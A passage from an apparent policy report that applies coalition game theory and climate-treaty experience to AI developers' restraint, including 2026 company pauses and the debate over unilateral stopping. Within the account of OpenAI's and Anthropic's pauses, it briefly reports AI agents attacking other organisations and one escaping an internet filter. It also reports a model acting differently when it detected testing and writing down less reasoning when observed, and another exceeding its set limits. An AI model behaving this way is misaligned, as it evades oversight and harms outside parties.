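| 2 | 0 (they do not hold back) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 11 | – | 13.5 |

If one of the three members left, the other two would each get 3 − 4 = −1 by holding back, so they would stop holding back too. The member that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5, so all three stay. A fourth developer would get 6 − 4 = 2 by joining, compared with 4.5 as an outsider. Joining a group that already holds back always lowers a developer's payoff by c − b, which is 2.5 here. Any group larger than three loses members, because a member that leaves gains that amount while the rest continue to hold back.

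All ten developers would prefer full cooperation, which gives each of them 11, for a total of 110. The stable group of three produces a total of 33. Even that is not guaranteed, because a single developer that joins an empty group changes nothing, so three have to join together.

### Large groups where little is at stake

As b gets smaller, the stable group grows, but cooperating becomes less valuable. In the table, b varies while the number of developers stays at ten and c stays at 4.

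| Benefit b | Stable group | Total gain from the stable group | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 52 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 33 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |

A coalition of nine developers out of ten holds together only when full cooperation would bring almost no benefit. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion with two models. In one, countries decide once whether to join. In the other, they meet repeatedly and can punish defectors, but only with punishments they would not prefer to call off. In both models, agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's prediction that treaties will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow.

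Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), uses a linear model like the one above to show that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many to count as small, or 200 can be few enough.

Groups are also small when members can choose how much to hold back. In the standard model of this choice, where costs rise with the square of the effort, at most three countries join (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*). Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, explains that each new member leads the group to aim higher, which moves its target further from what any member would choose alone and so increases the temptation to leave.

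A less ambitious group can achieve more because more developers stay in it. Suppose q units of restraint cost a developer q²/2, and each unit gives all ten developers a benefit of 1. A developer acting alone chooses 1 unit, so total restraint without an agreement is 10. If a group of m developers maximizes its members' joint net benefit, each member contributes m units. The largest such group that holds together has three members, which brings total restraint to 16. If the group asks each member for only m/2 units, six stay. Each of the six also contributes 3 units, and the total rises to 22. Harstad calls this "modesty may pay", and Barrett later came to a similar view of treaties that every country must join. On this reasoning, moderate common standards for AI companies could reduce risk more than a strict limit that only two or three accept.

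Osmani and Tol point out that the standard model cannot explain treaties with very high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties restricted trade with outsiders.

### Penalties, payments and clauses

In the example with ten developers, joining lowers a newcomer's payoff by 2.5, so a fixed penalty of more than 2.5 on outsiders makes joining worthwhile. In practice, the penalty is likely to grow with the group, since being shut out by nine companies hurts more than being shut out by two. If each member imposes a penalty of 0.5, an outsider facing five members loses 2.5 and has no preference, while one facing six loses 3 and does better by joining.

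This creates a tipping point at six members. A group of four or five shrinks back to three or stops growing, while a group of six attracts a seventh member and then the rest. Once all ten are in, a member that left would get 13.5 − 4.5 = 9 instead of 11. The calculation assumes that members lose nothing by imposing the penalty.

A minimum-participation clause, under which nothing binds until enough parties have joined, can take a group past the tipping point. Suppose the threshold is seven and six have joined. The seventh party gets a payoff of 6.5 if it joins. If it stays out, it would get only 6, even if the other six went ahead without it.

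Without a penalty, a clause that cancels the agreement if too few developers join works only if the parties really would abandon it, and that threat may not be believable. If the clause required all ten developers, the tenth would appear to choose between joining for a payoff of 11 and refusing for nothing. But if it refused, the other nine could drop the clause, hold back anyway and get 9.5 each instead of 0. Knowing this, the tenth would stay out and collect 13.5.

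Members can also pay outsiders to join. A fourth member loses 2.5 by joining the group of three but gives the existing members 1.5 each, or 4.5 in total, so they can compensate it and have 2 left over. Repeating this would bring in all seven outsiders. The three founders would end up with about 5.2 each, up from 0.5, but the seven they had paid would get 13.5 each.

Every developer would therefore rather be paid than be a founder, and the founders would be tempted to leave. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments financed by the group itself could enlarge it, even to include every country, but only if some countries had committed themselves. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, likewise objects that models of such payments neglect free riding among the donors. Nordhaus adds that members can quarrel over how to divide the gains. If three regions agree to split a gain of 300 equally and a majority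 can rewrite the deal, two of them can switch to 110, 110 and 80, and a majority can overturn any other division in the same way.

Members could also build the agreement around a technical standard that becomes more useful as more parties adopt it. If each member gained 0.5 for every other member using the same standard, joining would again be worthwhile in a group of six or more, without any need for punishment. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) gives the example of the MARPOL treaty, which used such a standard to limit the oil that tankers release into the sea. A similar standard in AI might be a safety test that cloud providers and insurers everywhere accept, so that a developer has to pass it only once. A cap on training compute would not attract members in this way, since a developer gains nothing by having the same cap as its rivals.

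The length of an agreement also affects how large a group can hold together. Harstad shows that under short agreements, a country that has already invested in clean technology tends to get a stricter limit at the next negotiation, because it can meet one cheaply. Countries therefore invest too little. AI developers might similarly put off building security or testing tools if having them meant accepting tighter rules. But this underinvestment can help hold a group together, because large groups prefer long agreements, while small ones prefer short agreements in the hope that others will join later. A country that stays out may therefore leave everyone with a short agreement and less investment, which makes free riding less attractive.

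### Nordhaus's climate clubs

Nordhaus tested penalties with a model of the world economy divided into 15 regions, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. Members of his club must keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and impose the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He combined four target prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%, and looked for groups whose membership no set of regions would gain by changing.

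In one example, the target carbon price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the United States is deciding whether to join a club that the other high-income countries have already joined. Without a tariff on nonmembers, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the difference comes from the tariffs themselves, which hurt the United States when others impose them and benefit it when it imposes them on nonmembers.

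| Target price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | How many of the 15 regions joined |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most, even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | 9 at a 1% tariff; all at 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 at a 2% tariff; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 at a 9% tariff; never all, even at 10% |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also ran the model without penalties, starting with a group of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The group fell apart in every simulation.

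Raising the target carbon price makes joining more expensive but doesn't change what the tariff costs a country that stays out. A large country that would choose a carbon price of $2.50 by itself must raise it by $22.50 to meet a $25 target. If climate damage is four times as high, the country would choose $10 by itself and must raise it to $100 to meet the target, and the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply as the price goes up. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target because so few regions joined. A strict AI rule would likewise need a heavier penalty than a mild one, and could achieve less than the mild one if the penalty were weak.

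These results depend on favourable assumptions. Nordhaus assumed that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders would not retaliate. In his model, a small tariff also benefits the country imposing it, whereas many sanctions hurt both sides. He offered the model as an illustration, not a treaty proposal, and warned that the approach could endanger the trading system. AI insiders may not have a penalty that costs them so little. Refusing to sell chips or models, for instance, costs the seller revenue.

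### What is different about AI developers

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than countries. The size of the stable group depends on c/b, not on the number of developers, so a group of three would deliver 60% of the possible gain if there were five developers and 30% if there were ten. Six companies signed the White House accord, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, but adding the leading Chinese developers would roughly double that number.

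Developers are also very unequal. In the example with ten developers, one developer's restraint is worth 15 in total. A company with 30% of everything at stake would receive 4.5 of that, more than the cost of 4, so it would hold back without any agreement. Smaller rivals could then free ride on it. Kolstad (2011) found that very unequal groups are less likely to be stable than groups whose members have similar resources. He also found that some concern for others' welfare tends to make the stable group smaller, presumably because fewer members are then needed to make restraint worthwhile.

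In the model, each developer's restraint helps equally. This fits additive harm but not frontier-driven harm, where three followers would achieve nothing by holding back. For weakest-link harm, Caparros and Finus (2016) report very different results for groups. If one careless release can undo everyone's efforts, a developer that breaks away loses the protection it hoped to enjoy for free, so members have less reason to leave. But developers also have little reason to join until they expect everyone else to.

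The risk of a catastrophe that would ruin the developer raises b, and a developer whose b is above c needs no agreement. But b leaves out harm to the public, so the stable group may be much smaller than the public would want.

Companies can also join an agreement and secretly break it, and Harstad notes that compliance can be harder to secure than membership. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, an unreviewed post written for LessWrong, uses invented numbers to show that larger fines deter cheats but also put off honest developers, who may be punished by mistake. In its example, inspectors catch half of all cheats but wrongly punish 6% of honest members. If following the rules costs 0.20, the fine must be above 1.02 to deter cheating and below 4.67 to keep honest developers from staying out. Membership becomes more valuable as the group grows, and at a fine of 1.46, joining is worthwhile only if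 verified members hold more than 36% of frontier capacity. Better detection deters cheats without putting off honest developers.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

So far, this section has assumed that each bit of restraint reduces the danger by the same amount. If disaster instead strikes at a particular threshold, developers have a much stronger reason to cooperate. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) illustrates this with an earlier experiment. Each group had six players with €40 each. If a group did not contribute €120 in total, each player faced a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Half of the ten groups failed, but the players could not talk to each other.

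Barrett shows that a treaty would solve the problem. Each of the six players gives €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five can cut their total contribution to €84, which is €36 short of the threshold. The player who left can then pay the €36 and keep €4, or refuse and expect to keep €4 on average. Both are much worse than keeping €20, so nobody leaves. The threat of disaster deters leaving as a penalty would, provided that everyone knows where the threshold is.

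In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

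Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss avoided the loss. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. None of the ten groups avoided it when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and none did when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. Groups with an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than those with a known one (about 158 chips against 147) but bought far fewer (77 on average against 151).

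If the threshold is known to be 150, a player who withholds the last chip needed to reach it saves €0.95 but loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, the same chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player. By this calculation, cooperation should survive as long as the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

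Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with 500 students.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
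| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation therefore collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as predicted. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 results so closely that both sets probably come from the same groups. Students playing for a few euros are also a weak guide to how companies or governments would behave.

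No one knows at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable, and expert opinions vary widely. Given these results, developers might promise a great deal and then do much less. Disagreement about where the danger begins should matter more than disagreement about how bad a disaster would be, so tests that narrow down the danger point would do more to help developers cooperate than better estimates of the damage.

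Cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. In the experiment, with a range of 100 chips, cooperation would become possible at a loss of €95, just over six times the actual one. A company that expected a disaster to destroy it might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty, but one that thought disaster unlikely would not. The uncertainty in the experiment also has an upper limit, since a group that buys 200 chips knows it is safe. Barrett found that cooperation normally collapses when uncertainty has no such limit, and AI developers have no point at which they can be sure of safety.

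According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, though often too little to avoid the loss. Where fear of the threshold is too weak, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. They doubt that warning signs will be enough, because the signs may come too late or may not narrow the range of possible thresholds far enough.

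## Moving first: one-sided and conditional restraint by companies

Any group of developers that holds back has to start with a company that stops before it knows what the others will do. In the last section's example with ten developers, a company that stops alone ends up worse off. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back while rivals carried on.

A company's restraint can be one-sided, holding whatever its rivals do, or it can be a conditional commitment, which holds only if named others do the same or lapses if they do not. Both companies' written policies have become more conditional since 2023, but the pauses they took in 2026 were one-sided.

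### Promises and the clauses that release them

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that the pledge no longer applies when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause now depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are as well as on its own safeguards. If American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, the conditions for a pause will seldom be met.

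The lead condition makes sense because a company that is far ahead can pause and resume before anyone catches up, while a company level with its rivals would fall behind if it paused. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports roughly the reverse, binding the leader when the race is close but not when the leader is far ahead. But their model does not include pauses, and a pause shorter than the lead would not let the runner-up win.

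OpenAI's 2025 safety framework said the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. This clause applies whoever is ahead. Between two companies, it could keep both careful, since each would know that its own carelessness would free the other. With many competitors, one careless company is enough to trigger it. If five rivals each had an independent 20% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 67%. The clause would then allow OpenAI to lower its standards, but would not require it to.

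Campaigners have asked for a different condition, under which each company promises to stop if all the others do. The group StopTheRace.ai planned a protest for 21 March 2026 outside the offices of major AI companies to demand this promise. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 424* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the organisers left out Google DeepMind because its head, Demis Hassabis, had already informally agreed to something similar. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy did not include a commitment. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness.

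In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. This is a good objection to any promise that requires unanimity. A promise that depended on only two or three leading competitors would be easier to trigger, but it would require Anthropic to hold back while the remaining developers carried on.

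### What OpenAI held back

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It also kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Rodriguez links the pause to OpenAI's discovery that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

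Around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe. The pause gave time for testing, but OpenAI released Astra despite the inconclusive result.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within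 its set limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

No rival has said that it paused because OpenAI did. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But by then it knew that its own models had broken into three organisations, which would explain the pause even if OpenAI had no influence on it.

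OpenAI's restraint also looks largely like self-protection. A model that attacks other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. By the last section's model, OpenAI probably gained more from restraint than it lost, so it needed no agreement with anyone. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company will hold back when the danger falls mainly on other people.

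### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 30 November he announced a delay to pretraining that, unlike OpenAI's pauses, was by his account not forced by an incident.

The delay has set back Anthropic's model development. Over several months the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reports that the company also fixed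 more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, but Amodei concedes that it will recover only some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A six-week delay gives up more progress than it would have a year earlier. METR, whose researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress equals about twelve weeks at the old pace. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of how investors viewed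 the delay.

Anthropic also introduced a trial waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams may still use the model if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction in check.

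A two-week wait covers only part of the time between models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If both had counted as advancing the frontier and training had ended at similar intervals, a 14-day wait would have covered a little under a third of that time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would have lasted longer than the whole interval, so researchers could not have used one model to improve the next before the next was finished. Tech Trenches also objects that the exemption for safety work depends on a line between safety and capabilities research that Anthropic draws for itself.

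Neither OpenAI nor Google has announced a similar wait. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, UA.News reports. Google would have good reason to adopt a waiting period, since Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. Freedom Bunker quotes him in a commentary mocking the contrast between Google's releases and Anthropic's caution.

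| Restraint in 2026 | Apparent reason | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Its agents' attacks and escapes | Anthropic paused some training too, after its own incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its limits in tests | No announced match |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Protection of weights; alignment | No announced match |
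| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Time to study each new model | No announced match; OpenAI proposed a different limit |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Outside checks on its safety work | OpenAI made the same pledge |

### What the evaluators can see

OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another. Amodei made his offer on 12 September, and Altman matched it almost immediately. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, notes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed the wider essay within 48 hours, but these endorsements did not commit Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI to admitting evaluators.

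Both companies had promised evaluators access like an employee's. By early December, Zvi judged that neither had fully delivered it. He wrote that both were letting evaluators in, but that real employee-like access is expensive and annoying to arrange, and that companies have intellectual property to protect even when they have no misconduct to hide. This is one observer's assessment, and the evaluators have not published a detailed account of what they could and could not see.

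METR's review of Anthropic suggests that even partial access can be valuable. It found that development had doubled in speed, and rivals would need this kind of information to coordinate their pace. But Fudenberg and Koh found that the information must also arrive quickly to deter secret racing. A year-over-year estimate can confirm that a company has slowed down, but it would come too late to catch a sudden burst of training.

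Outsiders have few other ways to check whether a company is keeping a pledge about the pace of development. The New Indian Express columnist writes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. If that is right, such a pledge is worth little unless someone inside the company can confirm compliance.

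### The quarrel over stopping alone

Some people think a company that believes it may be building something catastrophic should stop. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander argued against that view in a post called *Against SURA*, coining the name for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under his definition, which Zvi quotes in his reply, companies that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if they expect others to race on. Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others will not.

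Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. The name comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, centered on a joint regulatory regime between the United States and China, as he explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Because he doubts that governments will agree to it, he also wants to protect what he calls Plan C, in which the more careful companies build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superhuman, they pause among themselves, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

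Alexander objects that SURA destroys Plan C. Plan C needs people who worry about alignment to work inside the leading companies, and stopping or quitting takes them out of the race without ending it. If Plan A then fails, as he expects, the outcome depends on the companies that never worried about alignment. He thinks Plan C is how many of the good futures come about. He also doubts that SURA makes a global pause more likely.

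Zvi agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best, that it may not happen and that advocates should prepare for failure. He thinks the need to prepare is Alexander's strongest point. He disagrees mostly about the effect of individual decisions. If every careful person left every AI company, Plan C would suffer, but one resignation or one company's restraint may help both plans by raising awareness and saving time. He also regards the argument that someone else will build the dangerous thing anyway as an excuse for doing wrong, and he disputes Alexander's claim that a full SURA position is the consensus among people worried about AI.

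The two men also disagree about how hard alignment is. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it extraordinary to expect a solution within a lead of 6 to 12 months. Zvi is unsure, but sees several ways the chance of catastrophe under Plan C might exceed 90%.

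Whether a careful company reduces risk by stopping depends heavily on its influence over others, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a global pause and 25% if the race continues. If the company carries on, there is a 10% chance of a global pause, so the total risk is 23%. If it stops, a global pause becomes more likely, but the race becomes more dangerous if it continues.

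| Risk if the race continues after the company stops | Chance of a global pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|
| 35% | 40% |
| 27% | 18% |
| 25.5% | 12% |

If losing the careful company adds ten percentage points to the risk, stopping has to quadruple the chance of a global pause to lower the risk overall. If the loss adds only half a point, raising that chance from 10% to just over 12% is enough. Alexander's argument is strong in the first row of the table and weak in the last.

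Some evidence supports Zvi's claim that quitting gets attention. Shortly before Amodei's first essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that everyone could die if development did not slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* presents the chief executives' calls for a slowdown as following his resignation. This order does not prove that he caused them, since the attack on Hugging Face and the employees' July letter both came earlier.

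Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, objects to Plan C on ethical grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He applies a principle from Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Plan C fails that test, he argues, because those who pursue it see themselves as the good side and accelerate to stay ahead of the bad side, as openly nationalist advocates of racing also do. A company that follows Plan C can reply that it really is more careful than its rivals, but its rivals may believe the same of themselves, and if all of them act on that belief, they produce the race they each say they fear.

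### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Alexander was criticizing a permanent stop with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied on 3 November, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), that this was a straw man and that much better kinds of one-sided pause exist. He proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped capabilities research. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or its smaller experiments too. If others do not pause in response, it resumes training. During the pause, it moves its capabilities staff to alignment and products, so nobody has to lose their job.

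The company would define the pause for itself and could fit the definition to its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating one that suits every developer. It would then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and move it towards one they could all adopt. This answers much of Alexander's argument, because the company keeps its staff, its models and most of its influence. Such a pause also moves the company towards the bottom row of the calculation above. The company would lose at most a few months of its lead, and according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the US would probably keep its lead over China even if all American labs slowed down.

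Irving also disputes the common assumption that a conditional promise, to pause if rivals pause, is simply easier to ask of a company than an immediate pause. The promise requires no action until the others agree, but he thinks it commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond. Companies do not usually act on such evidence.

If Google announced a halt to frontier training but continued smaller experiments and bought more chips, a company that had promised to match a pause would have to decide whether this counted as one, and its investors would have an incentive to argue that it did not. A company that pauses alone only has to decide about its own training runs. Years of conditional pledges have not yet produced a coordinated pause, which fits Irving's point.

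His own proposal has some of the same difficulty. The company would resume if nobody had followed, but deciding that nobody has can be as ambiguous as deciding that someone has. A fixed end date, extended if a named rival stops a specified kind of training, would make the decision easier.

Anthropic's delay resembles Irving's plan in some ways. The company defined the delay for itself, moved staff to safety work and kept selling its products. But it continued small-scale capabilities research, and the end of the delay depends on the company's own progress in security and alignment. Anthropic did not invite rivals to join or announce that it would extend the delay if one did, so the delay is a weak test of whether rivals would follow a pause.

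### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Amodei wants to slow down more than most chief executives do, but he rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his first essay, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if companies spent the time on alignment.

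Under the first essay's plan, companies in democratic countries would need an antitrust exemption to agree on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei also outlined four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause, so he does not rule out a pause.

The second essay puts more weight on law. Mynavi News lists its five principles, which would cover companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block them. Independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the period, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could stop the training or deployment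 of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. States could mostly go further than the federal law.

Zvi accepts most of these proposals but says Amodei has not separated his reasons for refusing a pause. The worry about authoritarian states applies only if China carries on, while the other two reasons would apply even if every country stopped. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. He also says Amodei does not explain how he would notice that safe development had become impossible, which makes his promise to stop in that case hard to rely on.

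The New Indian Express columnist criticises the first essay for seeking both a slowdown and a wider American lead. The columnist uses a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other (the assurance game), or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's essay assumes the last outcome and proposes tighter chip controls in response. According to the columnist, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it comes to fear catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not stop it. Chip controls can still give the leader longer to pause, but on this account the leader would also need to show the laggard its evidence of danger.

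### Whether a company can use the time

An older objection is that a pause would not help alignment research. Belrose (2023) made it in *AI pause will likely backfire*, when many people were calling for a six-month halt to large training runs. She argued that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, so one may not advance while the other stands still. As evidence she pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued philosophy on LessWrong and ran occasional toy experiments, and in her view they achieved little.

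The comparison is weaker in 2026 because researchers before 2020 lacked capable models, whereas a company that pauses now can keep studying the ones it has. Anthropic's waiting period includes time for this kind of study. Rodriguez makes the same point about the public, who could keep using today's systems while companies stopped building stronger ones. Belrose's claim that safety and capabilities research are hard to separate still matters, because an exemption for safety work could let capabilities work continue under another name.

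A commenter on the same post rejects one-sided pauses for different reasons, writing that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and favours the least responsible developers. The discussion also raises the possibility that progress partly catches up after a pause, so powerful AI arrives later but with less time to react to the final steps. Anthropic's delay could have a mild version of this effect. Its small-scale research continues, so the training run that starts in January may include improvements that would otherwise have come in the run after it.

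### How to tell whether an example works

Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition leads others to adopt it. For example, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an inflated idea of its appeal.

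The best evidence for the strategy would be a rival that copied a burdensome measure without being forced to by an accident or law. OpenAI's promise on evaluators is weaker evidence because it came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then the company already needed to reassure the public, and METR had already investigated the attack. Altman may have followed Anthropic's example, or he may have promised what he would soon have had to accept anyway.

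Google's response to the 14-day wait would be a better test. If Google adopted a wait before Congress acted and let evaluators confirm it, the example would probably have worked, especially if Google slowed its recent pace to do so. A public endorsement with no change in its training schedule would show only that endorsing a wait requires little sacrifice. SpaceX would be a harder test, since none of its staff signed the July letter.

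A rival in the middle of a training run cannot react to a six-week delay as easily as to a six-month one, so we can infer little from the lack of a response by early December. Anthropic's conduct in January will be more informative. If its security work is not ready and a competitor has released a better model by then, a further delay would show that Anthropic will hold back even at a real loss. If it starts on time, outsiders will need the evaluators' account to know whether it finished the work or ran out of patience.

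Past cases suggest that scientists follow one another's restraint more readily than competing firms do. Homeland Security Newswire contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which did much to keep research on altered DNA from outrunning knowledge of its risks, with Boeing's effort to catch up with Airbus. Under that pressure, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. AI companies employ many scientists who have asked for restraint, but Anthropic has also had public shareholders since its share listing on 19 November, and it has told them that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

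## Environmental agreements with partial membership

AI companies have only a few months' experience of holding back while rivals carry on, but governments have decades of it, because many environmental treaties at first bound only some countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, grew from a few dozen signatories to include every country. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases, but the United States abandoned it before it took effect and Canada withdrew afterwards. Free riding threatened both treaties, which differed mostly in what a country lost by staying out and how much it would have gained by acting alone.

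### How the Montreal Protocol reached everyone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up into the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFC does about the same damage whichever country releases it, so the harm adds up across countries. At first only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Montreal Protocol*). They included the United States but few developing countries. The original target was a 50% cut from 1986 levels in the production and consumption of five major ozone-depleting substances (EARTH Magazine, *Benchmarks*).

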